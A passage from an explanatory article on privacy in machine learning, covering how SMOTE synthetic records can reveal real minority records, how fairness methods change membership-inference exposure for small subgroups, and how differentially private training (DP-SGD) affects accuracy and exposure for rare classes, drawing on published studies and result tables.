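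### How SMOTE makes new records

Synthetic records seem to offer a way out, since they are not copies of anyone. The best-known method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which dates from 2002 and comes built into Microsoft's Azure machine-learning service. For each new record, the program does the following:

1. Pick a real record, A, at random from the small class.
2. Find its nearest neighbours within that class, usually five, and pick one of them, B.
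3. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
4. Place the new record at A + u × (B − A), which is a point on the straight line between A and B.

Here is an example with two invented patients who had the same rare operation:

| Record | Age | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Real patient A | 30 | 2 |
| Synthetic, u = 0.25 | 35 | 4 |
| Synthetic, u = 0.5 | 40 | 6 |
| Synthetic, u = 0.75 | 45 | 8 |
| Real patient B | 50 | 10 |

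Among the synthetic patients, each additional five years of age corresponds to exactly two more days in hospital. This pattern comes entirely from the records of A and B and is not a medical fact about the operation. The program could not have produced it without A's record in the training set. The synthetic records therefore contain information about two particular people, even though they match neither.

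SMOTE's synthetic records also add little information about patients outside the data. If the youngest real patient in a class is 30, no synthetic patient will be younger. A class with one member has no neighbours to interpolate towards, so SMOTE can only copy that record. Yes-or-no features in hospital and purchase records cause another problem, because the midpoint between a patient with diabetes and one without has a diabetes value of 0.5, which no real patient can have. A variant of SMOTE for mixed data handles these features separately.

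Ahmad and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained with SMOTE. Part of that limit shrinks only as the number of real minority records, n₁, grows, however many synthetic ones the developer adds. One term is roughly proportional to (k/n₁)^(1/d), where k is the number of neighbours and d the number of features. With ten features, having ten times as many real records reduces this term by only about 21%. The actual error may be well below the limit, but the result gives no reason to expect that synthetic records can replace real ones.

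### What SMOTE reveals

In *SMOTE and Mirrors*, Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025) measured the leak on eight public two-class datasets covering subjects such as mammography, proteins and solar flares. The datasets had 336 to 11,183 records, 6 to 32 features, and imbalance factors from 8.6 to 130.

Two common privacy checks had missed the problem. One trains a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, and treats the classifier's failure as a sign of safety. On SMOTE's output, almost none of the records the classifier labelled as real were real. The classifier relies on overall differences between the two sets, and interpolation leaves few. Real records were also so scarce in the enlarged class that the classifier could usually be right by labelling nearly everything synthetic.

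The other check measures how far synthetic records are from the nearest real one, on the assumption that distance means privacy. This assumption fails in the example above, where the synthetic patient of 40 is as far from A and B as a point between them can be, yet lies exactly on the line joining them. A more elaborate test based on the same idea checked whether the synthetic data could link two parts of a real person's record. Its accuracy averaged 0.16 and varied erratically between datasets.

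Ganev and colleagues then ran membership tests on up to 100 minority records per dataset, training 200 small neural networks for each record. They also tried to recover the real minority records from a synthetic dataset alone. These are the results for five of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | Membership AUC, real data only | Membership AUC, with SMOTE | Real minority records recovered |
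|---|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli proteins | 8.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Abalone, age class 7 | 9.7 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 62% |
| Solar flares | 19 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Mammography | 42 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Abalone, age class 19 | 130 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Average of all eight | | 0.58 | 0.68 | 85% |

Every record the researchers recovered was real. Recovery was complete in all four datasets with an imbalance factor above 20, because greater imbalance makes the program generate more synthetic records for each real one. The researchers could also separate real from synthetic records almost perfectly when the two were mixed without labels.

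The last column of the table applies only to a developer who releases the synthetic records. A hospital that keeps them and publishes only its classifier faces the smaller risk shown in the two AUC columns. The experiment does not establish that interpolation caused all of the rise in average AUC from 0.58 to 0.68, because SMOTE also gives the minority class more weight and plain copying was not tested for comparison.

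Recovery also depended on precise numbers. On one dataset, adding noise of about one part in 100,000 to each column cut the share of records recovered from 100% to at most 10%. Ganev and colleagues expect this much noise to make the data less useful, but few classifiers would be sensitive to such small changes. Rounding ages to whole years would usually move the points further. Rounding would not make the data safe, though, because membership tests do not need the points to line up exactly. On a heart-disease dataset and a customer dataset, in which half the features were categories, the method recovered only the numerical features, but it did so for nearly every minority record.

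### Methods that favour disadvantaged groups

Fairness methods aim to treat groups similarly, for example by making error rates similar across races. For a small group, this means requiring better performance without adding any people. Chang and Shokri studied equalised odds, a constraint that requires the model to make errors equally often in each group among people with the same true outcome. Their training method fits the model repeatedly, changing how heavily it penalises different errors, until the groups' error rates on the training set match.

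They measured exposure as the accuracy of the best loss threshold for each subgroup. These are their results for decision trees trained on law students' records, before and after they imposed the constraint:

| Subgroup | Share of data | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new students | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, unfavourable outcome | 2.7% | 43.4% → 54.3% | 10.8% → 11.8% | 0.711 → 0.818 |
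| Non-white, unfavourable outcome | 2.3% | 70.1% → 54.5% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 0.726 → 0.745 |
| Non-white, favourable outcome | 13.5% | 99.0% → 99.6% | 92.2% → 94.0% | 0.541 → 0.555 |
| White, favourable outcome | 81.5% | 99.8% → 99.7% | 98.6% → 98.1% | 0.510 → 0.515 |

The constraint equalised accuracy on the training set but not on new students. In the first row, training accuracy rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on new students by one, so nearly all the improvement was memorisation. Chang and Shokri conclude that fairness reduces the privacy of "unprivileged" subgroups, by which they mean the subgroup the original model classified worst. Here that subgroup consists of white students with a rare outcome, so the result is better evidence about small classes than about racial minorities. In their computer-generated data, the worst-classified subgroup belonged to the smaller group. Its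 exposure rose from 0.607 to 0.683, and its accuracy on new records rose from 42% to 54%.

In July 2026, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, published a broader comparison. They used six public datasets, covering bank marketing, criminal reoffending, law students (two sets), credit and medical spending, plus the same kind of computer-generated data. On these they trained decision trees, neural networks and random forests, which average the answers of many trees. They tested five fairness methods:

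| Method | What it changes | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The weight of each training record | Often slightly lower for minorities |
| Synthetic records | The number of records per group and outcome | Lower on some datasets, higher for some subgroups in neural networks |
| Feature adjustment | Features that correlate with group membership | Inconsistent |
| Error-rate constraint | The training | Much lower in random forests, poor results in trees and neural networks |
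| Output adjustment | The predictions after training | Close to guessing, with unpredictable losses of accuracy |

Overall accuracy mostly stayed within three percentage points of the original, but accuracy for single subgroups changed by up to 33 points. The smallest subgroups generally remained the most exposed, whichever method the researchers used.

Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the benefit of reweighting mainly to a better model. If the model classifies a small group more confidently in general, one person's record changes its predictions less. But a larger weight also increases that record's influence, so the net effect could be an increase or a decrease.

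Another possible reason is that this kind of reweighting does not always favour the smallest subgroups. It weights each combination of group and outcome by the share it would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In Chang and Shokri's law data, 15.8% of students are non-white and 5.0% of all students have the unfavourable outcome, so non-white students with that outcome would make up 0.79% of the data if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 2.3%, so their weight is 0.34. This smallest subgroup would therefore count for about a third as much as before, which may protect its members but is unlikely to improve predictions for them.

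### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree where they overlap. Chang and Shokri used the same error-rate constraint as the 2026 audit and applied it to decision trees and neural networks, for which the audit also found poor results. The large reductions in exposure came from random forests, which Chang and Shokri did not test.

Reweighting fixes the weights before training, whereas the constraint keeps changing the penalties for errors until training error rates match, and a flexible model can make them match by memorising individuals. In Chang and Shokri's law data, the constraint raised the exposure of the worst-classified subgroup only from 0.561 to 0.583 in decision trees limited to five successive questions, but from 0.874 to 0.955 in trees allowed 15. A developer can also equalise error rates by making the model less accurate for other subgroups. When Chang and Shokri adjusted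 predictions after training on their computer-generated data, the worst-classified subgroup's exposure fell from 0.639 to 0.55, but accuracy on new records in another subgroup fell from 85% to 48%.

Both studies used the thresholds that worked best on the records under test, so they probably overstate the exposure of very small subgroups, as Kulynych and colleagues warned can happen. The small variation across 20 runs, which Suleymanov and colleagues cite as evidence that their results are not artefacts, does not rule out a bias that every run shares, and averaging the runs does not remove one. As they describe it, their version of the likelihood-ratio test fits its bell curves to a whole subgroup instead of to each record, so it could miss a few highly exposed people.

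The favourable results look less reliable under stronger tests. In *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025) examined three fairness methods on law, bank and reoffending data, and found that standard attacks understate leakage at low false-positive rates, especially for sensitive subgroups. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods designed to raise accuracy in the worst-classified group, and found that these methods did not consistently reduce privacy exposure. Models trained with them relied less on misleading features but memorised their training records as much as ordinarily trained models did.

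Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained classifiers on photographs of faces, with one group outnumbering the other nine to one. Fairness methods made the usual membership tests less successful, mostly by lowering the models' confidence on their training photographs. But an attacker who could query both the original model and the fairer one learned more by comparing their outputs. Replacing a biased model with a fairer one may therefore increase exposure if the old version remains available.

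## Limiting one record's influence with differential privacy

Differentially private training sets a limit on a patient's exposure by restricting how far any one record can move the model's parameters. Adding, reweighting or synthesising records may lower that exposure, but doesn't set a limit on it. The usual private training method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

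### How private training works

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step so that the program handles each record separately:

1. Draw a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the loss on that record changes as the parameter changes. The length of this list measures how hard the record pulls on the model.
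3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed cap, C, to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the capped gradients, then add bell-curve noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where the developer chooses z.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Repeat, keeping account of the privacy cost of every step.

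Adding or removing one record changes the total in step 4 by at most C, and noise of a similar size hides the change. Drawing the batch at random also helps, because a step reveals nothing about a record outside its batch.

The simplest way to account for the cost is to add up the epsilons, so 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each give a total of 10. Rosenblatt and colleagues also cite a tighter rule, advanced composition. In return for a small extra δ′, it puts the total for m steps at

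√(2m × ln(1/δ′)) × ε + m × ε × (e^ε − 1).

With δ′ = 0.00001, the bound on total privacy loss for the same 1,000 steps is about 1.6. DP-SGD software uses methods that give even tighter bounds. The final guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, so no combination of queries can weaken it. But it usually doesn't cover the trial runs in which developers choose their settings, as Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues acknowledge in *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), a study of private models for hospitals.

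### Why small classes lose most

The noise is equally large whichever classes are in the batch, but classes with fewer records contribute less signal. In the earlier example, 10,000 records are divided among 100 classes, with 459 records in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. If all the gradients in a class point the same way, one pass over the data can move the parameters by up to 459 × C for the largest class and up to 5 × C for the smallest. With batches of 256 and z = 0.8, a pass takes 39 steps, and the noise in any one direction adds up to a standard deviation of 0.8 × √39 × C, or about 5 × C. The largest class's maximum signal is far larger than this noise, while the smallest class's is only about equal to it. More passes help because the signal grows in proportion to the number of passes and the noise only with its square root, but each pass also raises ε.

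Rosenblatt and colleagues derive a similar result for a simple classifier that uses a private estimate of each class's average. The average's sampling error shrinks as 1/√S, where S is the number of examples, but the privacy noise shrinks as 1/S. Reducing S from 459 to 5 therefore multiplies the sampling error by about 10 and the privacy noise by about 92.

The cap on gradient size adds to the problem by removing most of the extra influence that badly classified records have in ordinary training. Without the cap, these records have large gradients, so a few unusual patients can affect the model more than many routine ones.

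Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, separated the effects of capping and noise using handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training set to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. Ordinary training classified 97% of new eights correctly. Capping alone or noise alone reduced this to 93%. With both, at ε = 6.23, accuracy on eights fell to 77%, while accuracy on twos fell only from 99% to 98%. By the end of private training, the average gradient for the eights still had a length of 110, against 11 for the well-represented digits. Since the cap was 1, all of these gradients counted about equally. Noise alone reduced accuracy less because the long gradients were large enough to outweigh it.

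Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. With only 50 examples of the digit 8, the network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

Factors other than class size also affect how much accuracy a model loses under differential privacy. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov privately trained a network to sort wildlife photographs, it generally lost the most accuracy on the smaller classes but did well on reptiles, although they were fairly scarce. The number of classes may matter too. Truex and colleagues found that a network trained privately at ε = 10 lost 14% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of photographs over ten times as many classes.

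### A limit on learning from a few records

Some of this loss would occur with any private method, not just DP-SGD. Suppose a developer removes a class's records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all S of them can change it by at most e^(Sε). Leaving δ aside,

P(correct, trained with S examples) ≤ e^(Sε) × P(correct, trained with none).

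Suppose a model trained without any examples of a rare operation would identify a new case 0.1% of the time. With five training examples, the probability is at most 1.2% at ε = 0.5 and 15% at ε = 1. The same inequality limits memorisation of a single record. In the earlier example, training on the thirty-year-old cataract patient's record raised the chance of a correct prediction from 15% to 95%. At ε = 1, it could raise that chance to at most 41%.

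But at ε = 1, the limit no longer restricts the rare operation once the class has seven examples, whereas the digit network failed with 50 examples and a weaker guarantee. Even if no method can reach the limit, much of the loss in that experiment probably came from the way DP-SGD learns and not from the guarantee. Pretraining can also help, because it raises the probability on the right-hand side of the inequality before the model trains on any sensitive record. That probably explains why the pretrained private model of Hu and colleagues did so well on a class with five training photographs.

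### Medical models and pretraining

Early results on medical data were discouraging. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. The AUCs here measure how well a model separates patients with an outcome from those without it.

| Task | Ordinary training | Private training | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
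| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Fourteen findings on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

(The first three rows are for logistic regression, which mostly coped with privacy better than the neural networks did.)

The losses were largest for predicting death and the X-ray findings, the two tasks with the fewest positive cases. Standard fairness measures showed no significant harm to minority groups, but the researchers think this is because performance had collapsed for everyone. They also estimated how much each training record contributed to each prediction, and found that Black patients' records became less helpful in predictions about other Black patients.

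The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it seems about how much privacy reduces accuracy. With much less noise and an ε of about 174,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, the AUC was still only 0.51. The training settings had therefore ruined the model even without a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Later work did much better by choosing different initial parameters. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained private classifiers on five collections of chest X-rays, with 591,884 images in total. They compared networks with random initial parameters to networks pretrained in four ways. The figures are average AUCs for five findings, and the last column gives the worst result for any sex or age band.

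| Starting point | Ordinary training | Private, ε ≤ 1 | Worst subgroup, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Unlabelled web photographs | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| Other chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

Pretraining on X-rays cut the loss from about 18 points to 5 and removed most of the disadvantage of having little data. Networks pretrained on labelled photographs lost 29 points on the smallest collection, which had 12,000 training images, and 13 to 17 points on the other four, which each had at least 77,000. Networks pretrained on X-rays lost 4 to 6 points on all five collections.

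Training fewer parameters also helped, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original network fixed and trains small additions to it. On the two collections where the researchers tried it, it roughly halved the remaining loss.

These gains may not extend to a rare operation. The network pretrained on X-rays had already learned the same five findings from labelled images, so it had little left to learn from the private data. In some runs its best version came after a single pass. A hospital can pretrain this way only if someone else has already collected enough similar cases. The five findings also do not test rare classes. The comparison favours the X-ray networks by an unknown amount, because they used a different learning rate when trained with differential privacy. When the researchers trained on four collections and tested on the fifth,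 which came mainly from intensive care, pretraining on X-rays did no better than pretraining on labelled photographs.

The pretraining X-rays also come from patients. The model in the last row of the table protects them with a guarantee of ε = 7.9, but scores about five points lower. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that guarantee doesn't limit how many of them a membership test could find.

### Rebalancing under a privacy guarantee

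Rebalancing the data to make up for the loss in small classes can weaken the privacy guarantee. Copying records multiplies ε, and other popular methods are no better. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that SMOTE, which interpolates between neighbouring records, can raise ε from 1 to about 213 when the data have 25 features and one synthetic record is made for each real one. The increase is so large because, with many features, one record can be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, and changing it could change all the synthetic records made from them.

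Bagging trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Earlier researchers had argued that the random choice of subsets makes bagging private without added noise. With 10,000 records and ten models that each draw 1,000 of them, their formulas give ε = 1, which seems acceptable, but δ = 0.63, because most records enter at least one subset and nothing hides them there. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that making δ acceptably small forces ε below 1/n, where n is the number of records, and the models then learn almost nothing. Training each model with differential privacy avoids this problem, but it divides the privacy budget among so many models that each performs poorly.

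Class weights are compatible with the privacy protection of DP-SGD, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had thought otherwise. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that the program can apply the weight before the cap, so no record's influence exceeds C. But capping after weighting also limits the weights' effect. If a rare record's gradient is already 110 times as long as the cap, a weight of 20 makes it 2,200 times as long, and the cap cuts it back to C. The weights can then help only by shrinking the gradients of common classes below the cap.

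Private synthetic data work differently. A program learns the overall distribution of the data under a privacy guarantee, then generates as many records of the small class as the developer wants. The synthetic records need no further protection, so the developer can train any classifier on them. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared this method with three others on the eight datasets that Ganev and colleagues later used to test SMOTE, at values of ε from 0.05 to 5. These are the average ranks, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst:

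| Private method | AUC | Accuracy on the worse class | Recall of the small class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, then boosted decision trees | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.26 |
| Logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.89 | 2.20 |
| Logistic regression with class weights | 3.19 | 2.59 | 2.11 |
| Neural network with class weights | 2.89 | 3.37 | 3.70 |

Synthetic data ranked first on seven of the eight measures, and weighted logistic regression had the best recall. The interaction between weights and caps may have hurt the neural network, but so may the small datasets and default settings. The ranks do not show how large the differences were.

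The winning method would be hard to apply to the Texas hospital stays. The datasets had at most 32 features, compared with 6,170 for the stays, and the researchers warn that private synthetic data gets much worse as the number of features grows. The method also cannot get around the limit for very small classes. A generator that has learned almost nothing about a class of five patients can produce thousands of records for it, but they will not resemble real records of patients who had that operation.

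### Protecting records or protecting patients

Most software draws individual records and caps the influence of each. As with the electrocardiograms, the guarantee therefore weakens with each additional record from the same patient, and ε per record becomes 10ε for a patient with ten. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is per X-ray. The intensive-care collection averages 3.6 X-rays per patient. For a patient with four, ε = 1 becomes ε = 4, and the maximum share of such patients that a test could find at a false-positive rate of 1% rises from 2.7% to 55%. For a patient with ten, the guarantee no longer restricts the test at that rate.

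This problem doesn't arise in the 2017 shopping data because each customer is one record. It does arise if a recommender treats each purchase as a record, since a customer with 200 purchases would have a guarantee of ε = 200 if each purchase had ε = 1.

To protect patients, the program can draw patients at random with all their records, add up each patient's gradients and cap the sum. This requires knowing which records belong to the same patient, and one of the five X-ray collections has no patient identifiers. It can also reduce accuracy. If five patients supply 50 records of a class, the class's gradients can add up to 50 × C in one pass with a cap on each record, but only 5 × C with a cap on each patient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a language model on Reddit posts, capping the combined update from each user's posts. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model relied more on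 very common words and did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies.

### Equal guarantees and unequal exposure

Under DP-SGD, the same ε applies to every patient with one record, but ε is an upper limit on privacy loss, and the actual loss can be much lower for some patients than for others. A patient whose gradients always reach the cap has the maximum influence the guarantee allows, and a routine cataract patient whose gradients are a tenth as long has a tenth of that.

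How much exposure can differ between groups depends on ε. Consider a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members in every group and does at least as well as guessing. Under the limits given earlier, the shares of members it finds in two groups can differ by at most 1.7 percentage points at ε = 1 and 19 points at ε = 3, while at ε = 10 the guarantee does not restrict the difference. A small ε therefore makes exposure nearly equal across groups by making it low for everyone.

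In *Privacy for All*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained private decision trees on Texas hospital stays and compared the share of members that a test found among men and among women. The difference was close to zero without privacy and reached 20 percentage points with it, which they present as evidence that privacy can make protection less equal. However, their measure ignores false alarms. If a test flags a larger share of women than men, it will find a larger share of female members even if it cannot tell members from non-members. On another dataset, Zhang and colleagues saw the test flag more people as privacy became stricter, so it found more members even though its precision fell to the level of guessing. The hospital result is therefore weak evidence of unequal exposure.

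Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, used the attacker's advantage, a better measure because it accounts for false alarms. They trained 400 models per audit and set a separate threshold for each record. Groups whose gradients contributed more to training were more exposed, so the researchers changed DP-SGD to give each group its own cap. At every step, the program makes a noisy estimate of each group's contribution. It lowers the cap for groups that contribute a lot and raises it, to at most double, for groups that contribute little. It then sets the noise according to the highest cap, which keeps the overall guarantee valid.

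These are the results at ε = 10. The gap is the difference in average advantage between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, DP-SGD | Gap, group caps | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, group caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Adult census records | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
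| Law students | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Faces | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |

Ordinary DP-SGD narrowed the gaps in exposure between groups but did not close them, and group caps narrowed them further. The gaps rarely narrowed because the safer groups became more exposed, since those groups' exposure fell or stayed the same in over 90% of cases. But all the gaps were small to begin with, and they reflect only group averages.

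Group caps could also make the accuracy problem worse. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the scarce class had the longest gradients and already lost the most from a shared cap. A lower cap for that class would weaken its signal further. Yang and colleagues report that their method did not widen the differences in accuracy between groups, but it also did not narrow the differences that DP-SGD leaves, which can be severe. In the 2026 audit by Suleymanov and colleagues, private training reliably lowered exposure, but for some subgroups, often small ones, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.
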